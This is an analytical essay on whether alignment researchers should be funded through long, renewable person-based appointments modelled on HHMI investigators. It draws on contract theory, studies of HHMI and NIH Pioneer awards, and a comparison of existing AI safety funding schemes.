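# Long-term appointments for alignment researchers on the HHMI investigator model

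## The HHMI appointment and the field of alignment research

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) is a private American research organisation that employs biomedical scientists at universities and institutes across the country. It appoints them for seven years at a time, lets them choose their research, and then decides whether to reappoint them, based mainly on what they did in that term. In its audited accounts, HHMI (2025) reported that it spent $846.5 million on medical research in the year to August 2025 and had net assets of about $27.6 billion at the end of that year.

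Alignment research is a much younger and smaller field than biomedical research. It studies how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than people. Researchers disagree about which methods will work. This is a reason to give good researchers time and freedom, but it will probably also make their work hard to evaluate.

### Project grants and person-based appointments

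Much academic research runs on project grants, which funders award for a described piece of work, usually with stated aims and a short term. A person-based appointment supports a named researcher for a fixed period without tying the money to a specified project. HHMI's *Scientific Research* calls this "people, not projects". In the first year the two can look much the same from inside the laboratory, but the difference matters when the researcher wants to change direction, because only the grant is tied to a particular project.

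Suppose an alignment researcher is funded to reverse-engineer a language model, which means using the model's internal activity to work out every step by which it reaches an answer. In her second year, she concludes that she won't get a full account. She would rather build simpler tools, such as a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity) that warns when a model is pursuing a hidden goal. This case is realistic. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), an entry in an annual survey of the field, describes a research agenda built on this preference for simpler tools over complete reverse-engineering.

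Suppose she holds a project grant on the terms of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research. NIH's *8.1.2 Prior Approval Requirements* lets her change her methods without asking anyone, but she needs NIH's written approval before changing the direction, aims or objectives of the approved project. NIH lists some signs of such a change: new specific aims, a new technology in place of the approved one, or a shift in any one budget category of 25 percent or more of the total award. Her university makes the first judgement about whether the change is big enough to report. She can therefore change direction, but she has to explain to the funder, in the middle of the grant, why she no longer wants to do the work it chose to fund, and some researchers will finish the old project to avoid doing so.

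A researcher with an appointment on the HHMI model can change direction without asking anyone. Neil Hunter, a UC Davis scientist with HHMI funding since 2009, told UC Davis' *HHMI Application Strategy Workshop* (2026) that investigators, as HHMI calls the researchers who hold these appointments and direct their own research, do not have to complete everything they proposed. He said that one of his laboratory's main projects grew from a small observation that the funding left them free to pursue. Hunter benefited from the funding and is recalling a success, so his account is good evidence of the appointment's terms but poor evidence of whether they produce better science.

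HHMI relies on retrospective review, which means it decides whether to renew an appointment mainly by what the researcher did in the past term. Nobody will hold her to the reverse-engineering plan, but at the end of the term she will have to show that she spent the years after dropping it well.

The contrast is also less sharp in practice than in the slogan. Hunter had two NIH grants before the HHMI appointment, has held NIH money continuously since, and told the UC Davis audience that HHMI generally expects its investigators to keep federal funding. Siobhan Brady, another panellist, who became an investigator in 2024, said the HHMI money paid for an idea that would have been too risky for a National Science Foundation panel. The typical investigator, then, has a long person-based appointment in addition to ordinary project grants, so a field that adopted the appointment without such grants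 would be copying only half of the arrangement.

### The contract

HHMI becomes a new investigator's employer and pays their full salary and benefits. The investigator remains on the faculty, and in a laboratory, at a host institution, meaning the university or research organisation where an investigator works while another body pays them. Before the first appointment at any host, the two institutions sign a collaboration agreement covering laboratory space, the occupancy fees HHMI pays for it, and intellectual property. Investigators assign their intellectual property to HHMI, which passes it on to the host but keeps a licence to use it in research. The laboratory usually has both HHMI and university staff, and HHMI field offices handle much of the purchasing and hiring.

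Employing scientists is a cumbersome way to support them, and HHMI does it partly for legal reasons. According to HHMI's *Finance & Investments* (2011), the institute has the status of a medical research organisation, so it must spend at least 3.5 percent of its endowment each year on medical research that it carries out itself. Related overhead counts towards that minimum, but grants do not. A funder without that status doesn't have this reason to employ scientists.

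HHMI appoints investigators for seven years and will renew the term indefinitely as long as the reviews go well. The seven-year term is fairly recent. The Scientist's *Hughes Institute Moves to Bolster Female and Minority Participation* described an older system with terms of three, five or seven years. The term was five years when The Cancer Letter's *Howard Hughes Medical Institute Seeks up to 25 New Researchers* (2014) announced a competition worth about $150 million, or roughly $1.2 million a year for each of 25 people. Montanari (2024), in *Howard Hughes Medical Institute to limit eligible universities for Investigator Program*, gives the current figure as about $11 million per investigator over seven years, or nearly $1.6 million a year. HHMI's commitment to the 26 investigators it named in July 2024 is therefore about $286 million. Investigators can also apply for capital equipment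 to supplement their core support.

In return, investigators must spend at least 75 percent of their professional time on research, which leaves at most a quarter for teaching, committees, running a department and everything else. HHMI's *Administrative Service, Leadership Roles, and Salary Supplementation* allows an investigator to chair a department or head a core facility, with approval, but not to be a dean, provost or university president. The host may not supplement the salary for research, but it may pay up to a third of the HHMI salary for approved administrative work, so someone on $180,000 from HHMI could receive at most $60,000 from the university.

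HHMI also restricts movement. Under its *Laboratory Head Transfers*, investigators can normally move to another host only after completing their first term and going through a review, although they may ask for an early review after five years. They must then wait at least seven years between moves. There are exceptions for family and medical reasons. Investigators also cannot take the appointment to certain destinations, including for-profit companies and research facilities run by the federal government. This restricts biomedical scientists relatively little, because most investigators want to be at universities, but some of the most sought-after places to do alignment research are companies and government institutes.

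HHMI has recently changed its rules for entry. In the competition that produced the 2024 group, applicants needed more than five and no more than fifteen years of professional experience after training, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2022). Applicants now need at least seven years since their first independent faculty post, and there is no upper career limit. HHMI now holds the competition every five years instead of every three. According to UC Davis, the next one opens on 28 September 2027, with a deadline of 7 March 2028. At renewal, a panel of distinguished scientists assesses the investigator's record and HHMI's scientific leadership then decides, according to UT Dallas' *Investigator Program*.

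### When HHMI does not renew

When HHMI decides not to renew an investigator's appointment after a review, it provides a phase-out, a final period of guaranteed support. *Investigator Phase-out and Gift Options* sets the standard length at two years. During that time, the scientist keeps full salary and benefits, the laboratory budget stays at the level it had when the phase-out began, and the host continues to receive payments for space. The stated purpose is to give the investigator time to adjust the laboratory's operations and look for other money.

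The two-year phase-out starts at the end of the current term or at the beginning of the month after the review, whichever is later. Suppose a first term runs from September 2025 through August 2032, and the review in November 2031 goes badly. The phase-out then runs from September 2032 through August 2034. The investigator gets nine years of support in all and almost three years' warning that it will stop, which is long enough for many doctoral students to finish. For the funder, a seven-year appointment is therefore a nine-year commitment. At the current average of nearly $1.6 million a year, the $11 million becomes about $14 million for anyone HHMI declines to renew, if spending is even over time.

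HHMI also tries to avoid a rush to spend at the end of an appointment. During the two years, an investigator can carry forward up to $500,000 of unspent laboratory money. If at least $100,000 remains when the appointment ends, the investigator can ask HHMI to give the remainder, up to $500,000, to the host institution for the investigator's continued research.

A larger gift is available when an investigator leaves early. If at least nine months of the phase-out remain, the investigator can end the appointment and have HHMI give the host the laboratory budget and base salary it would have paid for the remaining months, up to $1.5 million. HHMI separately gives the host the space payments it would have made. The money must support continued research at an HHMI host, so a scientist leaving for a company post that HHMI would not approve gets nothing from this clause. HHMI pays no indirect costs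 (a university's charge for general overheads) on any of these gifts and does not let the host deduct such costs from them.

Investigators with at least two successful reviews can instead request a phase-out of up to five years. They keep their full salary and an unchanged laboratory budget, as in the standard phase-out, but receive no gift at the end. They must make the request between the start of the fifth year of their term and one year before the scheduled review session, and the request is binding. HHMI examines the written review materials before it approves a request. If HHMI denies the request, the investigator can still go through the ordinary review. An investigator who goes to review without requesting the longer phase-out and fails gets the standard two years.

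A senior investigator therefore has to choose between leaving with five years of support and standing for review. A failed review brings two years of support, and a successful one brings at least nine (a new term of seven, plus a phase-out of two). Counting only years of support, the review is the better choice when the chance of passing is above three in seven, or about 43 percent. A cautious person would want better odds, since failing a review is also unpleasant and colleagues hear about it. This choice should lead some investigators who doubt their prospects to leave without being rejected, which spares the reviewers some of their hardest cases.

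A new programme could not count on this for a long time, because with seven-year terms an investigator first becomes eligible to ask after eighteen years. Someone appointed in 2027 would become eligible in 2045. The two-year phase-out, with its gifts, is the part of the policy that matters for an alignment funder starting now.

### Alignment research

Alignment research addresses a problem with training AI systems to behave in certain ways. The training can produce a system that behaves well in the cases developers checked while pursuing something else, or that follows an instruction in a way nobody wanted. Some researchers try to specify more exactly what a system should do. Others look inside models for the causes of their behaviour (interpretability) or build tests of what models can and will do (evaluations, or "evals"). A more theoretical group studies what it would take for a very capable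 system to accept being corrected or switched off, a property called corrigibility.

The field is growing fast and its categories keep changing. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025) contains about 800 links, up from about 300 the year before and 200 in 2023, though it attributes part of the increase to a more thorough search. It added sections on topics such as model specifications (written statements of how a model ought to behave) and character training, and gave evals a top-level section because the subject had grown so large. It also warns that its compilers are not specialists in almost any of the work they cover and spent only about two hours on each entry.

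Alignment researchers work in AI companies, university groups, nonprofit organisations and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, or independently on grants. The companies have large teams, the most advanced models and the computing power to experiment on them. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that work that depends on frontier models suits the companies, but that they have no advantage in many other kinds of inquiry and that outsiders can test assumptions that do not fit any company's plans. The UK institute created The Alignment Project, which funds independent research in subjects from complexity theory to cognitive science. It is a project-grant scheme in the sense above, typically paying £50,000 to £1 million per project.

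Many alignment researchers call their field pre-paradigmatic, meaning that its members do not yet share problems, methods and standards for a good answer. The term goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, whose *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) described scientists in mature fields as working within paradigms. A paradigm is, roughly, a body of shared theory and method, together with model solutions that show newcomers what good work looks like. Computational complexity theory, the study of how much computing a problem requires, has a paradigm. Its specialists can recognise the type of result in a new paper, such as a lower bound or a faster algorithm, and have been trained to judge its value.

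Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short note by a group working on the theory of agents, applies that term to alignment generally because researchers have no agreed set of concepts, theories and methods, though it adds that they broadly agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems that need explaining. Even that agreement is partial. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists core problems and the research agendas that address each, including 24 for the difficulty of specifying human values and six for corrigibility, but it labels the whole list "noncanonical", the product of one particular view of the field. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, question even the goal, arguing that a fully aligned end state is out of reach because general-purpose models have too many possible uses and outputs for anyone to list.

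The label is imprecise. One participant in *Conversation about paradigms, intellectual progress* remarked that people in the field use the word without agreeing on what it means, and that most do not seem to have read Kuhn. The label probably fits theoretical work better than experimental work, where two researchers who disagree about everything else can still run the same evaluation and compare the scores. They may still dispute whether the score has anything to do with the danger they are worried about.

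### What changes when the model moves

That dispute makes retrospective review harder. Biologists on a panel may disagree about how important a discovery is, but they usually agree on what it would take to establish it. Two competent alignment reviewers could disagree more deeply about the researcher who gave up on reverse-engineering in year two. One could see a sensible correction and five years of useful tools. The other, who thinks that only a full understanding of models will help once they are very capable, could read the same papers and see someone who abandoned the real problem for an easier one. Neither is making an elementary mistake, and the field has no settled results that would prove either of them wrong. OpenAI, which has more data on the question than most, concedes that nobody yet knows which approaches will last.

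It is also hard to find people to sit on the panel. HHMI can draw on all of biomedicine, but rough estimates for 2025 put the number of people working full-time on technical AI safety, a somewhat wider category than alignment, at about 600 worldwide. Excluding the candidate's collaborators and rivals, employees of companies with a commercial interest in the outcome, and people who depend on the funder running the review may leave only a handful who know the candidate's subject well.

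Funder concentration is high in alignment research outside the companies, meaning that much of the money comes from one or a few sources. The Alignment Project, which OpenAI describes as one of the largest dedicated funds for independent alignment work to date, totals a little over £27 million. That is about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own contribution, or enough for three investigators at HHMI's level of support. An alignment researcher might cost less because they don't need to house lab animals, though computing is expensive. OpenAI is one of the fund's backers, with $7.5 million, and states that its money does not influence the selection of projects.

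HHMI's two-year phase-out is based on the assumption that a scientist who loses the appointment can find support elsewhere. That is reasonable in biomedicine, where the investigator has probably held NIH grants all along. An alignment researcher outside the AI companies may have only two or three other possible funders, and they may well have heard why the first one stopped paying. A researcher who foresees this in year two of the appointment has a strong reason to stick to work the funder already likes, even if the contract allows other work.

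## Evidence on funding people instead of projects

Researchers have good reason to stick to work their funder already likes, given how the funder will judge them. Economists have worked out in some detail what kind of contract would lead researchers to take more risk, and it looks a lot like the HHMI appointment. It is harder to establish whether the appointment improves their science. The best-known study found that it nearly doubles a scientist's output of very highly cited papers, but that figure probably overstates the effect.

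### Why a funder might tolerate failure

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) builds on a standard problem in decision theory called the two-armed bandit. In each of two periods, a worker succeeds or fails using either a familiar method with a known chance of success or a new one whose chance she can learn only by trying it. Manso calls using the familiar method exploitation and trying the new one exploration. The new method looks worse than the familiar one at first, but better if it succeeds once.

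Suppose, for illustration, that the familiar method has a 50 percent chance of success each year. The new one has a 40 percent chance in its first year, and a success would raise the estimate for later years to 90 percent. A researcher who uses the familiar method for two years can expect 1.0 successes. If she tries the new method first and keeps it only if it works, she can expect 1.06. That total is 0.4 from the first year, 0.36 from continuing with the new method after a success, and 0.3 from returning to the familiar one after a failure.

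The gain comes entirely from the second year, when she can use what she learned in the first. With one year, she should stay with the familiar method. With seven years, the same plan gives about 4.4 successes instead of 3.5, and the new method would be worth trying even if its chance of success in the first year were only about 15 percent. This is the basic case for a long horizon, and it doesn't depend on incentives.

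Incentives matter because the funder sees only her results, not which method she used. Suppose a year's proper work on either method takes one unit of effort, and she still has a 20 percent chance of success if she barely works. Manso's formulas then give the cheapest contract that gets her to try the new method.

| Results over two years | Chance if she tries the new method | Chance if she keeps to the familiar one | Total payment |
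|---|---|---|---|
| Success, then success | 36% | 25% | 5.1 |
| Failure, then success | 30% | 25% | 3.3 |
| Failure, then failure | 30% | 25% | 0 |
| Success, then failure | 4% | 25% | 0 |

The contract pays her nothing if she succeeds in the first year and then fails, because exploration rarely produces that pattern. If she fails first and then succeeds, she gets 3.3 for the same number of successes. If the new method were riskier still, with a 30 percent chance of success in the first year, an early failure would be better evidence of exploration than two successes in a row. Manso calls such cases radical exploration, and in them the best contract may pay her for the failure itself.

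The funder also has to commit to these terms in advance. If it instead offers a new contract each year and pays for success in the first, the researcher will use the familiar method, which is more likely to succeed. If it pays for failure in the first year, she will do nothing, since that is the surest way to fail. Only the second year's results can show whether she explored or used the familiar method, and a funder that is free to set new terms by then will offer just enough to keep her working. Manso proves that no series of short contracts can match the long one. With the numbers above, short contracts cannot get her to explore at all unless the new method takes at least an eighth less effort than the familiar one. Annual contracts do just as well when the funder wants familiar work.

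Threatening to dismiss a researcher after an early failure helps if she is tempted to slack, but makes things worse if she is tempted to play safe. In the second case, the funder may do better by promising to keep her on even when, after the failure, it would rather let her go. Manso gives academic tenure as an example of such a promise. HHMI's contract is another, because the term covers the early failures, the phase-out works like severance pay, and renewal rewards success that comes late. The contract fits Manso's theory only loosely, though, because HHMI does not vary an investigator's salary with results.

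Manso's argument also gives a funder a reason to stay in contact during the term. The plan works only if the researcher finds out whether her first attempt succeeded, so a funder that can judge this better than she can should tell her promptly and without penalty.

Ederer and Manso tested the theory in a laboratory with three pay schemes. One group got a fixed wage, another a share of profits throughout, and the third a share of the profits from the second half only. People in the third group explored more and were more likely to discover a novel strategy. This is decent evidence that the mechanism exists, although an experimental task is very different from a research career.

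Later theory complicates the case for patience. *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac et al., 2016) models a worker who knows her own ability and a funder who does not. The funder's best contract typically leads a less able worker to stop experimenting too early, even though some good experiments are lost. The worker in Manso's model has no hidden ability, so the model offers little guidance on whom to fund. HHMI appoints people who have already shown what they can do, which makes the effect of its contract hard to measure.

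### The HHMI study

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared 73 HHMI investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. The investigators were already ahead when HHMI appointed them, so a simple comparison could not have isolated the effect of the appointment. Nintil, a blog that critiqued the study, calculated from its tables that the average investigator at the time of appointment had 1.3 times as many papers as the average prize winner and 2.3 times as many in the top 1 percent by citations.

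The study handled this in two steps. The first, propensity weighting, estimated each scientist's probability of appointment from their high-impact papers as senior author, NIH funding to date, sex, degree, career age and type of laboratory. It then gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled investigators. The second step, difference-in-differences, compared how much each group's output changed after the appointment date, which cancels out any constant margin by which investigators had always been better.

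In Azoulay and colleagues' preferred estimates, appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39 percent and of papers in the top citation percentile by 96 percent. Investigators also published 35 percent more papers that were cited less than any of their pre-appointment papers, after adjusting for year of publication. Compared with the prize winners, they took up newer topics, changed topics more, and were cited by a wider range of journals.

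The extra flops give little support to the idea that HHMI investigators took more risks. Azoulay and colleagues emphasized the flops because, if HHMI had only picked the best people and taken credit for them, one would expect more hits but not more failures, whereas people taking bigger risks should have more of both. But the investigators had 35 percent more flops and published 39 percent more papers, so the share of their papers that flopped would have barely changed. The hits give more support, since they grew much faster than total output.

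The evidence on topics is also mixed. One of the study's measures of novelty was the age of the keywords attached to papers. Nintil notes that the difference in keyword age was about 0.027 years, or ten days. The difference was not statistically significant in the study's simpler specification.

### How much of this did HHMI cause?

The main objection is that HHMI's judges knew things about the candidates that the statistics did not capture. They read the papers and interviewed the finalists. If they could recognise scientists who were about to do remarkable work, those scientists would have pulled ahead of similar-looking prize winners even without the money, and a difference-in-differences analysis would attribute the widening gap to HHMI's funding.

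Nintil compares this to picking fund managers. Among the hundred best performers of the past five years, some are skilled and others were lucky, and their records look the same. Afterwards, the lucky ones fall back towards the average while the skilled ones keep performing well. In the study's graphs, the investigators' output of top papers kept rising after appointment while the prize winners' declined, which is consistent with this pattern. The study did not explain the decline.

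Nintil adds that the model predicting who would be appointed explains only 16 percent of the variance. Nintil calls the model a Poisson regression, but it is a logit, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. For a logit, the 16 percent measures how much better the model fits than one with no information about the candidates, rather than a share of variance in the ordinary sense. Either way, the model leaves most of HHMI's choices unexplained.

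A low figure matters less than it seems to, because it could mean that HHMI's judges chose almost at random among equally strong candidates. No model could predict such choices, and the comparison would be close to a proper experiment. The study has a problem only if the part of the choices that the model can't explain reflects real differences in the candidates' promise. Nintil suspects that it does. This is probably right to some extent, since HHMI would be unlikely to interview candidates if it thought the interviews were uninformative.

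Azoulay and colleagues had some answers to the objection that HHMI may simply have picked more adventurous scientists. The HHMI investigators and the early-career prize winners were similar at the outset in the novelty of their topics and the breadth of their citations. Much the same people sit on the panels for HHMI and for the prizes, so HHMI's judges were unlikely to be much better at spotting adventurous scientists. Universities also nominated the candidates at that time, which limited the chance that adventurous people had put themselves forward. That last point was not very strong, because a university that knew what HHMI liked would nominate accordingly, and it does not apply to today's open competition. Azoulay and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out that HHMI's judges were good at picking scientists who would have done unusual work anyway.

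The size of the effect also depends on the method. The 96 percent estimate comes from difference-in-differences with propensity weights. According to Nintil, the study includes a caveat that this version is more prone to bias when the groups were already on different paths, and the simpler version gives 43 percent. For a scientist who would have written ten top-percentile papers without the appointment, the two estimates imply about twenty or about fourteen with it. Both could be too high if HHMI's judges had any ability to predict scientists' future success.

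Another difficulty, which the critique mostly leaves out, is that HHMI investigators had more money. HHMI's support was worth roughly $1 million a year by Nintil's estimate, and investigators could hold NIH grants as well. Their NIH funding fell from 1.35 times the prize winners' level before appointment to 0.82 times by the end of their careers, but HHMI's money must have more than made up for that. The study therefore measures the combined effect of more money, more time, more freedom and a famous name. It cannot show how many top papers the same scientists would have written with bigger NIH project grants instead.

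The funders also differed more then than they do now. Azoulay and colleagues, drawing on grants going back to 1960, described the typical R01, NIH's standard project grant, as lasting three years. According to Nintil, fewer than a tenth of R01s run for three years or less, and the usual length is five. HHMI's term is seven years, but more than 80 percent of investigators win renewal, partly because the first review is lenient, and the median investigator has had about 16 years of support. If the study found a real effect of time, it may be the effect of some 15 years of support, which a new programme offering a single seven-year term would not reproduce.

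### The Pioneer Award and the cost of an appointment

NIH has its own version of the HHMI appointment, the Director's Pioneer Award, which supports scientists for up to five years based on their record and a broad idea. NIH still offers the award, which provides $700,000 a year in direct costs, or $3.5 million over the full term. An evaluation of the 2004 to 2006 awards, which Nintil reviews in detail, had better comparison groups than the HHMI study. It compared the 35 winners with finalists who missed out, HHMI investigators, researchers with similar records who held ordinary R01 grants, and randomly selected R01 holders. Ninety-four experts also rated 1,923 papers for impact and innovation, including up to about five of each researcher's best.

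The Pioneer winners did about as well as the HHMI investigators. Both groups did better than the finalists, who did somewhat better than the matched R01 holders. The random R01 holders did worst. The experts rated a winner in the bottom quarter of the Pioneer group about as highly as a matched R01 holder in the top quarter. Half the winners' papers appeared in the top 1 percent of journals, compared with 30 percent of the matched group's papers.

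The finalists should be the best comparison because they nearly won, but they had slightly weaker citation records than the winners before the award. The ratings are also biased toward the winners, who had more money and wrote more papers. The best five papers out of thirty will usually look better than the best five out of fifteen, even if the scientists are equally good.

However, the winners published no more per dollar than the matched group. The evaluation also compared the Pioneer awards with 30 random portfolios of R01 grants, each with the same total cost as the awards. A portfolio typically produced about twice as many papers, so a Pioneer paper would have to be worth about twice as much as an ordinary one for the award to break even. Pioneer papers fell short of this when measured by total citations, because most of the random portfolios received more citations than the Pioneers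 did. The matched R01 holders also received more.

A funder who wants breakthroughs might give up a hundred decent papers for one that changes the field, and the most cited Pioneer papers did get more citations than the most cited papers in the random portfolios. But the matched R01 holders, who had similar records and ordinary project grants, did about as well on that measure. The evaluation also doesn't count top papers per dollar, which would matter most to such a funder. The award may be a good buy for breakthroughs, or the money may have gone to very good scientists who would have used ordinary grants equally well.

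An earlier report on the award suggests that many winners would have done at least part of their research without it. Among applicants who did not win, 80 percent still did at least part of their proposed research, and 24 percent did all of it, with other grants or without funding. Of 21 winners who answered questions about their own work, seven had changed direction during the award and six considered their project a failure. These last two figures are encouraging because they show that winners used the freedom and that some took risks that did not pay off.

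### Funding many and stopping early

Some theory counts against long appointments. Nintil describes a 2015 model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues in which a funder looking for breakthroughs does best by starting many projects and ending those that show little promise. Intuitively, if nobody can pick the breakthroughs in advance, the funder should make many small initial grants and then continue funding the projects that seem to be working.

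Nintil objects that the model treats the supply of projects as fixed. Researchers decide what to propose partly by guessing what will keep its funding. If they expect the funder to cut anything that looks weak after a year, they will propose projects that look good after a year, and not the slow ones the funder hoped to find. This is Manso's commitment problem from the funder's side.

Both models favor dropping weak ideas early. In the example above, a failure in the first year lowers the new method's estimated chance from 40 percent to about 7 percent, and the researcher drops it at once. Manso's model differs in that the researcher keeps her job when she abandons an idea, so she can be honest about it, whereas a researcher whose salary depends on the project has an incentive to insist that it needs another year. A funder could follow both models by giving people long appointments and expecting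 them to change direction often.

Early stopping also depends on informative early results. A year of data will usually show whether a new assay works, but it is much less likely to show whether a theoretical approach to corrigibility will, so a funder that stops such work after a year is mostly stopping it at random.

### Who gets the next award

Person-based funding has a further drawback if past winners keep winning for reasons unrelated to their work. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage, or the Matthew effect. In records of nearly 110,000 applications to fourteen programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America, 26 percent of applicants who won early-career funding later won a further award, compared with 15 percent of those who did not. Most of the gap reflects differences between the applicants. Among those who narrowly won or narrowly lost, the figures were 20 and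 18 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

In a statistical model covering all applicants, not only the close calls, earlier funding does increase the chance of later funding, mainly because winners are more likely to reapply. An average applicant had a 36 percent chance of reapplying within five years after winning and a 29 percent chance after losing. Reviewers did not give past winners higher scores. A funder worried about cumulative advantage could therefore start by writing to the good candidates it turns down and encouraging them to reapply.

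The same records show that, for applicants near the funding line, winning early-career funding had no visible effect on the impact of their work. Among all the narrow winners and losers, including those who never applied again, citation rates after the first decision were about the same. Among those who did apply again, narrow losers had published more highly cited work in the meantime than narrow winners. This is weak evidence that early rejection makes researchers better, because weaker losers may have given up, leaving the stronger ones in the comparison. These were mostly ordinary competitions rather than HHMI-style appointments, but the result is a reason not to assume that funding promising people will increase their citations.

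The Canadian Institutes of Health Research, Canada's main public funder of health research, began a large person-based scheme called Foundation Grants in 2014. The scheme offered established researchers up to seven years of support for a whole programme of work. In 2019 the funder decided to end it, largely because the awards had gone disproportionately to senior researchers, to men and to biomedical science. That is a serious objection to how the scheme chose people, but it does not show whether the recipients did better work than they would have done on project grants.

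### What carries over to alignment

The percentages from the HHMI study do not carry over to alignment research. HHMI chose its 73 investigators from all of American biomedicine, and the comparison group of 393 prize winners is about two-thirds the size of the entire full-time technical AI safety workforce. An alignment funder making even twenty appointments would have to go much further down its list, to people with shorter records, and the HHMI study provides no evidence about such people. Citation percentiles also mean less in a young field. They require a large body of comparable papers and some general agreement about which ones deserve attention, and in a field of a few hundred people, a popular research agenda can get many citations simply because many people work on it.

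The cost comparison probably carries over to alignment, and it should worry a funder with a small budget. For the price of one investigator at HHMI's rate, an alignment funder could pay for a good number of project grants, and the Pioneer evaluation gives no reason to think the investigator would produce more in total. To justify the appointment, the funder has to believe that a few exceptional results matter much more than many useful ones. This belief is reasonable in alignment, but neither the HHMI study nor the Pioneer evaluation tested it.

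An appointment might change what research gets done more in alignment than in biomedicine. Most unsuccessful Pioneer applicants did at least some of the research anyway, because American biomedicine has many sources of money. Alignment researchers outside the companies have few, so work that loses one competition is more likely to go undone, or to be done inside a company on the company's terms. To measure this difference, a pilot would have to follow the candidates it rejected as well as those it appointed.

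Manso's argument carries over on the condition that reviewers can recognise a success, because his model assumes that everybody agrees on what counts as one. Suppose that reviewers in the example always recognise a success with the familiar method but miss half of the successes with the new one, because they do not share its assumptions. Under the contract in the table, the researcher's expected payment from trying the new method falls from 2.8 to 1.8. The familiar method still brings her 2.1, so she stays with it. The contract now rewards the conventional work it was meant to discourage, even though the funder has tolerated early failure and committed in advance, as Manso recommends. For alignment, then, a long appointment is unlikely to produce much exploration unless reviewers can recognise good work of a kind they would not have done themselves.

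## Which existing schemes come closest

Alignment researchers can already apply for several schemes with some features of an HHMI appointment. The closest is the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs programme, which funds researchers at Canadian universities for five years at a time and often renews the funding, though it pays far less than HHMI. A British fellowship pays about three-quarters as much as HHMI, but for at most five years. Neither is specifically for alignment or advertises support for researchers whose funding ends.

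### Six tests

Six features of the HHMI contract can serve as tests for a scheme. The funder should choose a person and let her decide what to work on. The term should be at least five years, as HHMI's was in 2014. The funder should be able to renew the appointment, and should base that decision on a review of her past work. The money should cover her salary and research costs, and the funder should phase it out if it decides not to renew.

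A scheme that fails the first test is a project grant, even if it does well on the others. The importance of the other tests depends on the researcher. A tenured professor doesn't need the salary and will still have a job if a fellowship ends, while someone at a small nonprofit may lose theirs.

The table applies the tests to four schemes that alignment researchers can use. AI2050 is a fellowship from Schmidt Sciences, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation. The Turing AI Global Fellowships bring AI researchers to Britain from abroad, and the GTR AI Safety Fund is a new Berlin fund for individuals and young organisations. The fourth, the Alignment Project, is an example of project grants. The table also includes the Freeman Hrabowski Scholars, HHMI's own programme for early-career scientists.

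| Scheme | Chooses a person | Term | Renewal | Renewal rests on past work | Salary and research costs | Phase-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHMI investigators | Yes | 7 years | Indefinite | Yes | Both | 2 years |
| Freeman Hrabowski Scholars | Yes | 5 years | Once, for 5 years | Yes | Both | None advertised |
| Canada CIFAR AI Chairs | Yes | 5 years | Yes | Probably | Part of both | None advertised |
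| Turing AI Global Fellowships | Partly | Up to 5 years | None advertised | – | Probably both | None advertised |
| AI2050 | Partly | 3 years | None advertised | – | Mainly research | None advertised |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Mostly | Not published | Not published | – | Varies | None advertised |
| Alignment Project | No | Depends on the project | None advertised | – | Project costs | None advertised |

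### People and their projects

Schmidt Sciences' AI2050 fellowship more or less chooses people but still pays for projects. Schmidt Sciences says the aim is to support exceptional people, and it chose the 2024 senior fellows for their existing contributions to the field (Schmidt Sciences, 2024). But the fellows also have particular projects. According to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, its members with 2026 fellowships include Francis Bach, who will build an external auditing system that checks whether an AI system's actions have enough evidence behind them, and Sahar Abdelnabi, who will work on the risks when AI agents trust each other too much. These are alignment problems or close to them, so the fellowship is a real option for alignment researchers.

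Schmidt Sciences may well let a fellow change projects, but the fellowship's short term makes this less useful. The researcher who gives up on reverse-engineering at the end of her second year would have one year left to build her simpler tools as an AI2050 fellow, compared with five as an HHMI investigator.

The GTR AI Safety Fund is more explicit about backing people. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, launched it in September 2026 with €50 million. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a regularly updated guide to the field's funders, reports that the fund supports individuals and early-stage organisations rather than set projects. Applicants send a CV and a proposal of one to three pages, and the fund aims to give a first response within 21 days.

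The "three to seven years" mentioned in the fund's publicity is the period of Beckers's €50 million commitment, and a single grant could be much shorter. The fund does not publish grant sizes, and it funds work ranging from initial research or computing to several years of building an organisation. A researcher might be able to negotiate something like an HHMI appointment, but the fund doesn't promise one.

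The UK AI Security Institute chooses proposals for its Alignment Project. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the first round, which drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute assessed them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team, so only one of the five criteria was about the people. It shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their budgets, delivery plans and explanations of how the research would lead to safer AI. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 succeeded.

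HHMI would not need most of this information to judge an investigator. Asking for it probably favours work whose benefits are easy to describe in advance. A researcher just starting on a theory of corrigibility may not have an honest theory of change.

Project grants attract people from other fields, which would be hard to do with long appointments. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris have a grant to study the incentives and rules around AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford have one to make the results of AI training easier to predict. Professors like these may try alignment for the length of a grant, but few would commit three-quarters of their working time to it for seven years. Since nobody knows which methods will work, a funder should want some of these people even if it also makes long appointments.

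### Five years, and then five more

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) runs the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which give each holder five years of dedicated funding (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR welcomes new and renewed Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*). The 42 chairs listed in *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent* (Davidson, 2026) included 20 renewals and brought the total to 143. CIFAR has been renewing chairs since at least 2023, when it and the Vector Institute in Toronto extended seven for another five years (Hemmadi, 2023, *CIFAR names 8 new research chairs under renewed Pan-Canadian AI strategy*). A successful holder can therefore expect about ten years of support.

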